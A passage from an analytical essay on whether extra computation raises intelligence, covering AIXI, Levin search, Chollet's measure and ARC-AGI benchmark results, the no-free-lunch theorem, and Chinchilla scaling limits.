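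AIXI adds decisions to this. Its hypotheses are whole environments. It calculates the expected reward of every possible plan under all the hypotheses together, where each plan includes how to respond to whatever it might observe later. It then takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, updates the hypotheses' weights and starts again.

In symbols, let *a* stand for an action and *e* for what the environment sends back, which is an observation and a reward *r*. All the hypotheses ν combine into one mixture, ξ:

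ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The last factor is the probability that environment ν would respond to those actions in that way. If the agent's life ends at step *m*, AIXI chooses at step *t*:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The sums run over everything the environment might send, and each maximum gives the agent's best response to what it has seen so far. Because ξ weights environments the same way Υ does, an agent's expected reward in the mixture is its universal intelligence. AIXI maximises that reward, so it has the highest possible Υ.

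No computer can run AIXI. Calculating K requires knowing whether any shorter program will eventually produce the same output, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever finish. Even without this problem, the planning would be impractical. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means comparing 10⁴⁰ sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by 100.

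In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) uses codebreaking to show that AIXI could learn a task from little evidence even if the task takes a lot of computation. RSA encryption protects a message with the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can read the message. A short program can find them by trying every possibility, so AIXI would need very little evidence to learn how to break the code. On a real computer, the same program would take impractically long.

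### What a finite computer can do

Hutter also designed a version, called AIXI*tl*, that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will bring. AIXI*tl* first generates every proof up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. At each decision, it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

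There are roughly 2ˡ programs of up to *l* bits, so each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps. No program within the limits can prove that it will get more reward than AIXI*tl* can. Hutter compares the idea to typing monkeys, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare. The search for proofs happens only once, but it normally takes much longer than all the decisions put together. AIXI*tl* also misses any program that acts well but cannot justify its estimates. Hutter found another method without the factor 2ˡ, but it needs an even larger fixed amount of computation.

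The computer scientist Leonid Levin had already published a similar method in 1973, for problems whose solutions are easy to check. His universal search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total time. A program that needs *t* steps therefore finishes by the time the whole search has taken *t* × 2ˡ steps. Nobody needs to know beforehand which program will work or how long it will take.

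With *C* steps in total, such a search can cover programs of up to about log₂(*C*/*t*) bits, so each doubling of computation extends its reach by about one bit. A computer that can spend 10²⁶ steps on a decision, and allows each program a million steps, can try about 10²⁰ programs. That is enough to cover programs of up to about 66 bits, or eight characters of ordinary text. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of such growth would add 33 bits, or four more characters. They conclude that computation would have to grow very rapidly for brute-force approximations of AIXI to make only linear gains in intelligence.

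These figures apply to blind search, which doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. A combination lock with ten wheels of ten digits has ten billion combinations, and a thief who gets no feedback may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, 100 attempts are enough. Training a neural network is more like the second case, because after each error the training program calculates how a small change to every parameter would have reduced it. Developers routinely train models with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 160 billion bits in total, which no feasible blind search could find.

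Genewein and colleagues point out that brute force fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that progress has come from more efficient search, for example by using learned estimates of how promising a position is. They also describe theoretical work suggesting that a large network trained to predict varied data could in principle approximate Solomonoff induction more closely as it grows. They say the arguments that today's methods could reach superintelligence this way are neither complete nor conclusive.

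But a simple program on a powerful computer may not be enough. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be very complex, even with unlimited computation and data. Solomonoff induction is an exception only because no computer can run it. Hutter also worried that evolution's enormous search may have stored results in human genes that an AI system starting from a simple design would take far too long to rediscover.

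### Games with a ceiling

No agent can score higher than AIXI, so intelligence has a maximum on this measure. Hutter illustrates a possible consequence by imagining worlds that consist of a single game. In noughts and crosses, the players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders. A computer can check them all and find a strategy that never loses. After that, more computation only makes it reply faster, so computing speed in such a world could explode without an intelligence explosion.

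Chess also has a perfect strategy: follow every line of play to its end, assuming that both sides always choose their best move. This search is far too large for any computer people could build, so a program can keep improving without ever reaching perfect play. Hutter allows that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player, and even harder games are easy to invent.

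The real world resembles chess in this respect, since computers can approach AIXI's score but never reach it. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the maximum but cannot rule it out. Even if humans are close to it, a small advantage might decide a competition, as a split second does in many sports.

Even if intelligence has an upper limit, a measure of it can still go to infinity. Suppose perfect chess counts as an intelligence *I* of 1, and the best program improves steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100 and one at 0.999 scores 1,000, and the score goes to infinity at the end of the year. The programs and their games are the same on both scales. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because the last thousandth is a tiny improvement in play.

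A logarithmic scale has a weaker effect, turning exponential growth in intelligence into linear growth, as the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Hutter's formula creates an infinity by stretching a finite range into an endless one.

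Engineers use a scale of this kind to measure the mean time between failures. If *I* is the share of tasks that a system gets right, it fails on average once in every 1/(1 − *I*) tasks. An improvement from 99 to 99.99 percent means one failure in 10,000 tasks instead of one in 100, which can matter a great deal to users. But an infinite score would only mean that the system makes no mistakes on those tasks. Ord sees a similar problem with the time horizon used by the AI evaluator METR, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still learn more slowly or be less creative than a person.

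### Dependence on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, because an interpreter can translate between the old machine and the new one. For Solomonoff induction, the change therefore adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent's beliefs affect what it tries and so what it can learn.

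The example starts with any computable rule of behaviour, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, and a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while AIXI follows the rule, but if AIXI ever breaks it, all rewards stop for good. As long as AIXI obeys, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so no observation makes the threat less credible. It breaks the rule only if it expects almost no reward from obeying. More computation cannot help, since AIXI already has an unlimited amount.

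The same construction undermines the measure Υ, because with a suitable reference machine, any computable agent can score almost the maximum, and an AIXI built for another machine can score almost the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Υ is entirely subjective, although AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This can free the agent from a bad starting belief, but the measure still depends on the reference machine.

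Another reply is that simple, natural machines may cause no trouble in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a working test that draws its environments at random from the programs of one such machine. This was the first machine tried, and it gave sensible results. Small changes to it made no qualitative difference. This is only one machine, but Leike and Hutter had to design theirs specially to cause trouble.

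Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the weights would limit what a high score means. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. An agent could therefore have a nearly perfect score and still be poor at medicine or engineering, which surely take far more than 100 bits to describe.

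### No account of resources

Υ depends only on what an agent does, regardless of how much computation it uses. Legg and Hutter openly accept that this makes a gigantic table of precomputed answers as intelligent as a clever program that behaves exactly the same way. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a machine can do, but it leaves open how much intelligence a given amount of computation produces. Ord contrasts this kind of definition with one by the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures capability per unit of input, such as data or computation. By Chollet's definition, a machine that doubles its computation to become 10 percent more capable has become less intelligent.

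The theory also explains little about self-improvement. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains it, and it cannot represent itself as part of the world. Researchers have proposed versions without this flaw. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours one called reflective AIXI, but notes that it still assumes unlimited computation, which leaves unclear how it would treat self-improvement. An agent with unlimited computation has no use for a faster chip or a more efficient algorithm, so it cannot serve as a model of the feedback a takeoff requires.

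### Which version of the premise the theory supports

The theory supports the conditional claim that more computation raises intelligence, given a suitable algorithm and data. As its limits rise, AIXI*tl* can choose from more programs and run each for longer. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that AIXI*tl* can be proved to converge under some conditions, depending on the strength of its proof system. But the theory does not show that the gains are large enough to matter, and for blind search they are tiny.

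Even unlimited computation is not enough by itself. AIXI still needs observations to learn from and a reference machine that does not give it a misleading prior.

The theory also does not imply that human-level intelligence requires a brain's worth of computation. Each action AIXI*tl* takes was computed by one of its programs in at most *t* steps. A machine that already had the right program could make the same decision with about 2ˡ times less computation, which for a 66-bit program is a factor of nearly 10²⁰. In these results, computation makes up for not knowing the right program, and each bit of the program that a designer already knows halves the computation required.

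## Whether intelligence exists apart from a class of problems

Legg and Hutter could put every machine on one scale because they gave simple environments more weight than complicated ones. In the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that such a scale makes no sense because intelligence has meaning only relative to a class of problems. If he is right, "more generally intelligent" may not describe anything that extra computation could produce. His claim is about what "intelligence" means. It is separate from the claim that a system needs information from the part of the world it acts on, though people describe both by saying that intelligence must be grounded in a domain.

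### Chollet's argument

Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument has four steps:

1. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems.
2. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, people can understand it only with respect to a specific problem.
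3. Every known intelligent system is highly specialised. A Go program plays Go, an octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human.
4. So general intelligence does not exist, and nobody can raise an agent's intelligence at will by improving its brain alone, any more than a factory can raise its output by speeding up one conveyor belt.

To support the third step, Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubts it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. A human brain starts with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and it needs these expectations to take control of its body.

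The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Chess strength has meaning only relative to chess, yet chess programs improved from beginner level to far above the world champion, partly because they ran on faster computers. A machine could likewise become vastly better at a limited class of problems, and if that class included designing AI systems, Good's feedback loop could still start. The argument is mainly a challenge to the idea that general intelligence is a quantity at all, and that challenge depends on the theorem.

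### The theorem in miniature

Suppose three points, A, B and C, each have the label 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner, the pattern-follower, always guesses that C has the same label as A, which continues both a constant series such as 0, 0, 0 and an alternating one such as 0, 1, 0. Another, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite. The table lists all eight possible labellings.

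| A, B, C | Pattern-follower's guess for C | Contrarian's guess for C | Equal weights | Weights that favour simplicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) | 1/8 | 4/16 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) | 1/8 | 2/16 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) | 1/8 | 2/16 |
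| 1, 1, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) | 1/8 | 4/16 |

With equal weights, both learners are right half the time, and so is every other learner. Whatever the labels of A and B, C is 0 in one remaining labelling and 1 in the other, so any guess about C is right in one and wrong in the other. More computation cannot help, because the first two labels carry no information about the third. The same holds for a learner that has seen 999 labels out of 1,000. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits Wolpert and Schaffer with the general proof that every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on unseen examples across all problems with two possible labels.

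The result disappears when simple labellings are given more weight. In the last column, each constant series has four times the weight of an irregular one, and each alternating series has twice the weight. Changing only this assumption about which problems occur makes the pattern-follower right 75 percent of the time and the contrarian 25 percent.

Weights that favoured irregular labellings would reverse the result, so the theorem shows that every learner depends on some assumption about the world. It does not show whether the same assumption can work in chess, medicine and engineering, which only evidence about the world can settle.

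### Regularities that domains share

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the labels in real datasets can be compressed. At most about one in 500,000 random strings of zeros and ones has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself, so random labels would almost never compress by even that much. They trained neural networks on tables of data and on photographs, then used the networks' predictions to compress the labels. On most of the datasets, the compressed labels and the compressed network together took up far less space than a plain list of the labels.

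They also tested whether a learner built for one domain could work in another. They took data on advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per feature, and trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. These networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. That was not the case here, but the networks still predicted well. In another test, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer arithmetic formulas. This bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained language models with random parameters produced repetitive sequences more often than chance would.

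Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no free lunch theorems are not directly relevant to building real models. Their datasets are not a random sample of the world's problems, since people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. But Chollet's first step works only if all problems count equally, and these results are strong evidence that they don't.

A regularity can also be simple to describe but slow to compute, like breaking a code by trying every pair of primes. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer, the usual design for language models, does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it cannot run many of the short algorithms that would generalise well. More computation can therefore let a learner use more regularities.

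### An ordering of learners

Yudkowsky's reply to the theorem uses four ways of predicting a coin that may not be fair. The least general rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before the first toss, the estimated probability of heads is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 2/3. A person can also notice patterns in the order of the tosses. Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, would learn any computable pattern.

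The next table shows how often each predictor would be right in the long run if it had to name the likelier side. The calculation assumes that a person who sees no pattern picks whichever side has come up more often.

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | H, T, T repeated | Fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.73 | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
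| Person who looks for patterns | 73% | 93% | almost 100% | 50% |
| Solomonoff induction | 73% | 93% | almost 100% | 50% |

The fixed rule has an advantage only at the start, on the one coin it suits. Laplace's rule catches up within a couple of hundred tosses and can also adapt to other coins. Solomonoff induction outperforms the person on patterns too intricate for people to notice. Being more general does not make any of them worse at predicting a fair coin.

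Yudkowsky calls this ordering informal, and it has exceptions. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the fixed rule is right half the time. Laplace's rule is right only about a quarter of the time, because whenever one side is ahead, the other comes up next. Calling one learner more general than another therefore requires saying which environments matter. Yudkowsky chooses the kind that the real world tends to produce, where a million heads in a row make another head more likely.

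The ordering also shows that greater generality takes both more computation and a different algorithm. The fixed rule needs no calculation, Laplace's rule needs two counters, and searching for patterns takes much more work. But running Laplace's rule on a faster computer would still not detect that H, T, T repeats.

The MIRI reply treats the octopus the same way. The part of the human brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed rule and be unable to learn to control a new body. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also predicts 0.73 but can still change. Another thousand tosses of a coin with 7 percent heads would lower the estimate from Laplace's rule to about 0.13. Nobody has done the experiment with a brain, but Yudkowsky points out that people learn to drive cars and fly aircraft, and he expects that they could learn to steer an octopus-like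 robot from a console. People have also walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do, because the methods of reasoning that work on Earth work there too.

These examples count against Chollet's third step, because a mind can start out specialised and still learn far beyond its original problems. They do not show how much computation or experience such learning takes.

In a response on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the same essay. He doubts that "intelligence" is a useful notion here, and expects that an algorithm will soon reach the highest possible IQ score but that this won't mean very much. But he thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. He expects science to keep accelerating mainly because people use its results to build better tools. His argument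 for faster progress therefore relies on having more of the abilities that scientists already have, and doesn't require a scale of general intelligence.

### General or universal

The dispute returned in December 2025, as the news site The Decoder describes in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, then an AI researcher at Meta, said on a podcast that people only seem general to themselves and are actually highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which computers play better than humans because humans lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, and that such systems could learn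 anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

LeCun's example is weak evidence of specialisation. A decathlete loses to the best sprinter and the best javelin thrower but is still the more versatile athlete. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a machine's failure at a seemingly obvious task does not by itself show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. LeCun's explanation even supports the link between intelligence and computation, at least in chess, because he attributes people's weakness at the game to too little memory and speed.

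The appeal to Turing machines is weak evidence for general intelligence. An old home computer is an approximate Turing machine, as is Bostrom's person with enough scrap paper, but nobody would call the computer generally intelligent. Learning means finding the right program from evidence, and "enough time" for that could exceed the age of the universe. Hassabis also points to what people have learned, which is better evidence. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

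LeCun and three colleagues developed the case against generality two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They answer Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention, and can therefore represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is true of every machine as well. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions that give a yes-or-no answer. A machine with a million bits of memory can represent at most 2^1,000,000 of them, which is less than one in 2^48,000. Almost all the functions it misses are patternless lists of answers. The count gives every function equal weight, as the no free lunch theorem does, so we can learn little from it about the problems people face.

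Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy must divide it among its tasks, so each task gets almost none as the number of tasks grows. This would follow if the tasks had nothing in common, but a child who learns to read makes the effort once and benefits in every later subject. The researchers accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but add that it can do harm when the tasks compete for a model's capacity. Their best example is AlphaFold, which dramatically improved the prediction of protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that task alone. They conclude that an AI system that predicts protein shapes should not also be the one that folds laundry.

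A general system can, however, contain specialists or choose among them. Goldblum and colleagues consider a program that tries 100 million different models on a problem and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 test examples. With more than 99 percent probability, the winner's accuracy on those examples differs from its accuracy on new ones by less than 3.4 percentage points. Choosing this way requires only a modest amount of data, but training 100 million models is impractical, so in this case a lack of computation keeps the system from being more general.

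Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of artificial general intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word, since many other researchers mean something close to this by general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods based on expert knowledge of a domain. Their only qualification is that a system still gains by concentrating on one domain.

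They would measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks. If speed is measured in clock time, a faster computer raises the score whenever the system has all the data it needs and only computation limits how fast it learns. Hutter's puzzle about fast and slow programs then has a simple answer, but only because the definition makes speed part of intelligence.

### Skill per unit of information

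Chollet had already replaced his flat denial with a measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats general intelligence as a matter of degree over a stated range of tasks, which he calls a scope. He compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a general factor exists, but even the fittest person cannot survive on Venus.

Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

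Chollet writes that people may build systems that generalise better than humans or cover a broader scope, and he does not infer that the human level is a maximum. This greatly weakens the fourth step in his earlier argument, because intelligence that is relative to a scope can still increase.

His measure separates intelligence from skill, because developers can give a program skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A program could master any video game by storing millions of positions with a good move for each and looking up the nearest match, without understanding anything new. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

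Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system turns information into skill:

intelligence over a scope = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · D / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task and ω is the value people place on reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training *C* that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course, so a system that often fails scores less. The other three terms are shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task:

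- *P*, for priors, is the share the system has before training.
- *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information it receives in training.
- *D*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing from both the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles every training example perfectly.

Suppose the shortest solution takes 100 bits, two systems each start with 20 of them, and *D* is 0.5. One system solves the task after receiving 30 relevant bits, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other needs 80, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. If everything else is equal, the faster learner is twice as intelligent on this task, even though both end up with the same skill.

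The formula has no term for computation, though Chollet mentions that others might add computing efficiency, time, energy and risk. Ord's reading counts computation as an input, so it applies only to a version of the formula that includes computation. Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet uses to measure information, also ignores running time. The short program for perfect chess therefore counts as a complete solution, although no real computer could finish running it. A system that starts with the rules of chess already has almost all the information in that program, so chess contributes almost nothing to its score.

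Computation alone can still raise the measure if it helps a system learn more from the same evidence. A program might be given three examples of a puzzle and test possible rules, starting with the shortest. If the right rule takes 30 bits, there are about a billion candidates of that length. A million tests will almost certainly miss the rule, but a few billion will find it from the same three examples, raising the program's score on that puzzle from zero. Once the program has found every short rule that fits the examples, however, further computation cannot determine which one is right. The program then needs another example or a reason to prefer one rule, as with the three labelled points.

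### How machines came to pass Chollet's tests

Chollet also designed a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose later versions are called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the original version shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that psychologists think is close to innate, such as that objects persist, that agents have goals, and how to handle small numbers and basic geometry.

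*PotARCin* (2026) takes "experience" in this setting to mean the examples within a puzzle, not a model's earlier training. In Chollet's formula, that training would be part of the model's priors. An ARC score does not correct for that training, so it is only a rough guide to his measure.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, was very difficult for AI systems in 2025. That May, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. The best entry in that year's public contest reached 24.03 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent, and all the winning programs can run offline. Among commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

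ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared and capped at 100 percent. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 percent. Reasoning between actions does not count against the AI. The score therefore rewards using computation to learn from less experience, which is the only way computation alone can raise Chollet's measure.

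The results depend heavily on the software that connects a model to the game, known as a harness.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | summer | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | summer | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
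| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. With OpenAI's software, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material, the same trained model scored almost five times as high. Chollet accepts such settings if every customer can use them and the developer did not design them for the test. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports a similar gap for GPT-6 Astra. The November scores on the standard setup come from two newsletters by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

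A high score achieved with software written for one game, however, may not carry over to another. In a test with Duke University, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and zero on an unfamiliar one. The programmers had supplied the knowledge that the model was supposed to acquire during the test.

In later results reported by ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* (2026), GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's software needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. So machines now learn new games of this kind from less experience than most people need. The organisers, the ARC Prize Foundation, do not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds and cover a limited range of abilities.

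It is unclear how much of the rise came from computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the 62.7 percent run cost $26,000, but successive models also differ in their training data and methods. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. If such training does explain the pattern, part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from better priors, which Chollet's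 formula would not count as greater intelligence.

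## What computation cannot supply without information from the world

An efficient learner, in Chollet's sense, needs little experience, but in most domains it still needs some. This is the other thing people mean when they say that intelligence must be grounded in a domain. Extra computation can help a system learn more from the information it has, but it cannot replace missing information.

### The data-processing inequality

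A theorem from information theory makes this limit precise. Let W be some unknown fact about the world, X the data a system has about it, and Y anything the system computes from X. The mutual information I(X; W), measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. The data-processing inequality then holds for every possible computation:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, and a test picks the right one 90 percent of the time. Identifying the disease takes one bit of information, and the test result supplies about 0.53 bits. A computer could analyse that result for a million years, or use it to simulate a million patients, and its diagnosis would still be right at most 90 percent of the time. Running two more independent, equally accurate tests and taking the majority result would raise that to 97 percent.

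Yet people and machines do learn by computation alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions mathematicians, who derive new results from axioms, and the game program AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the rules. By the standard measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because a short program containing the rules and the learning method already determines the result. Finzi and colleagues explain that these measures assume an observer with unlimited computation, who would immediately see everything that follows from the data, while a real observer has to work it out.

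They therefore define information for an observer with a limited number of steps, T. Among all programs P that run within T steps, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term, called epiplexity, is the length of the program in bits. It measures how much structure the observer can learn from the data. The second term is the number of bits the observer still needs to specify the data once it has the program, so it measures how much still looks random. An encrypted message, for example, looks entirely random to anyone without the key or the computing power to break the code.

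To test the idea, the team used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The team ran three such rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces regular patterns, but made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. They kept improving with longer training on rule 54, which mixes order with disorder. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn with more training.

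The inequality sets a limit, and computation helps a system get closer to it. How much computation helps depends on how far below the limit the system starts.

### What a larger model gains from the same text

For language models, researchers have estimated this distance. They measure a model's error by its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

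L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the unpredictability of text, which even an ideal predictor could not remove. The next term is the error from the model's limited size, and the last is the error from limited training data. If N grows without limit while D stays fixed, the size term vanishes and B/D^β remains.

Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built to test its conclusions. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published constants. Their estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these values to Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and to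 larger hypothetical models. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Error from size | Error from data | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100× | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
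| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

According to the formula, a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would beat an infinitely large model that had only Chinchilla's data. The exact floor is uncertain, since the constants as first published put the error from data at 0.16 instead of 0.075. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also shows that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the computing budgets used to fit it, and an infinitely large model is the most extreme case.

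The formula also assumes that a model is trained on each text only once. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the last term partly to incomplete training, since a single pass allows a limited number of parameter updates. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from information in the text that the model did not learn, and that more computation could recover.

### Unlimited computation on a fixed amount of text

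The simplest way to recover it is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, but the gains then shrink rapidly.

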